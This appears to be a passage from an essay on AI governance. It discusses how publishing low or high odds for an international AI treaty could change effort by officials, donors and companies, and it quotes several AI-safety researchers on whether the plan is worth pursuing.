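An estimate of a treaty's chances can influence the people who would have to negotiate it. An official who reads that experts give a deal a 5 to 20% chance may decide to prepare for a race, and donors may move their money elsewhere. Marius Hobbhahn described a mild version of this reaction. When he first read Plan A, he thought that too many unlikely things had to go right, and he took that to mean the plan was "unrealistic". He later concluded that the problem was hard and that this was the best plan available.

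It would be rational for people who believe the lowest estimates to put in somewhat less effort. Suppose a campaign multiplies the odds of a deal by 1.24. It would add about one percentage point if the chance of a deal was 5%, three if it was 15% and five if it was 40%. If campaigns work like this, these people should expect less from each one. They may still find campaigning worthwhile, because each point is worth a great deal if an agreement greatly lowers the risk of takeover.

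When *AI 2040* came out, Greenblatt said that Plan A "isn't likely to happen" but that pushing for something like it seemed worthwhile, partly because a badly executed version would still help. Kokotajlo told Axios, in a remark thezvi quotes, that it was good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

Planners could avoid the problem by not publishing their odds, but then readers might mistake a recommendation for a forecast, as some did anyway with *AI 2040*. A high estimate could also do harm. Officials who thought a treaty was likely might put off building the verification devices it needs, and companies might race in the meantime, assuming that governments would soon stop everyone.
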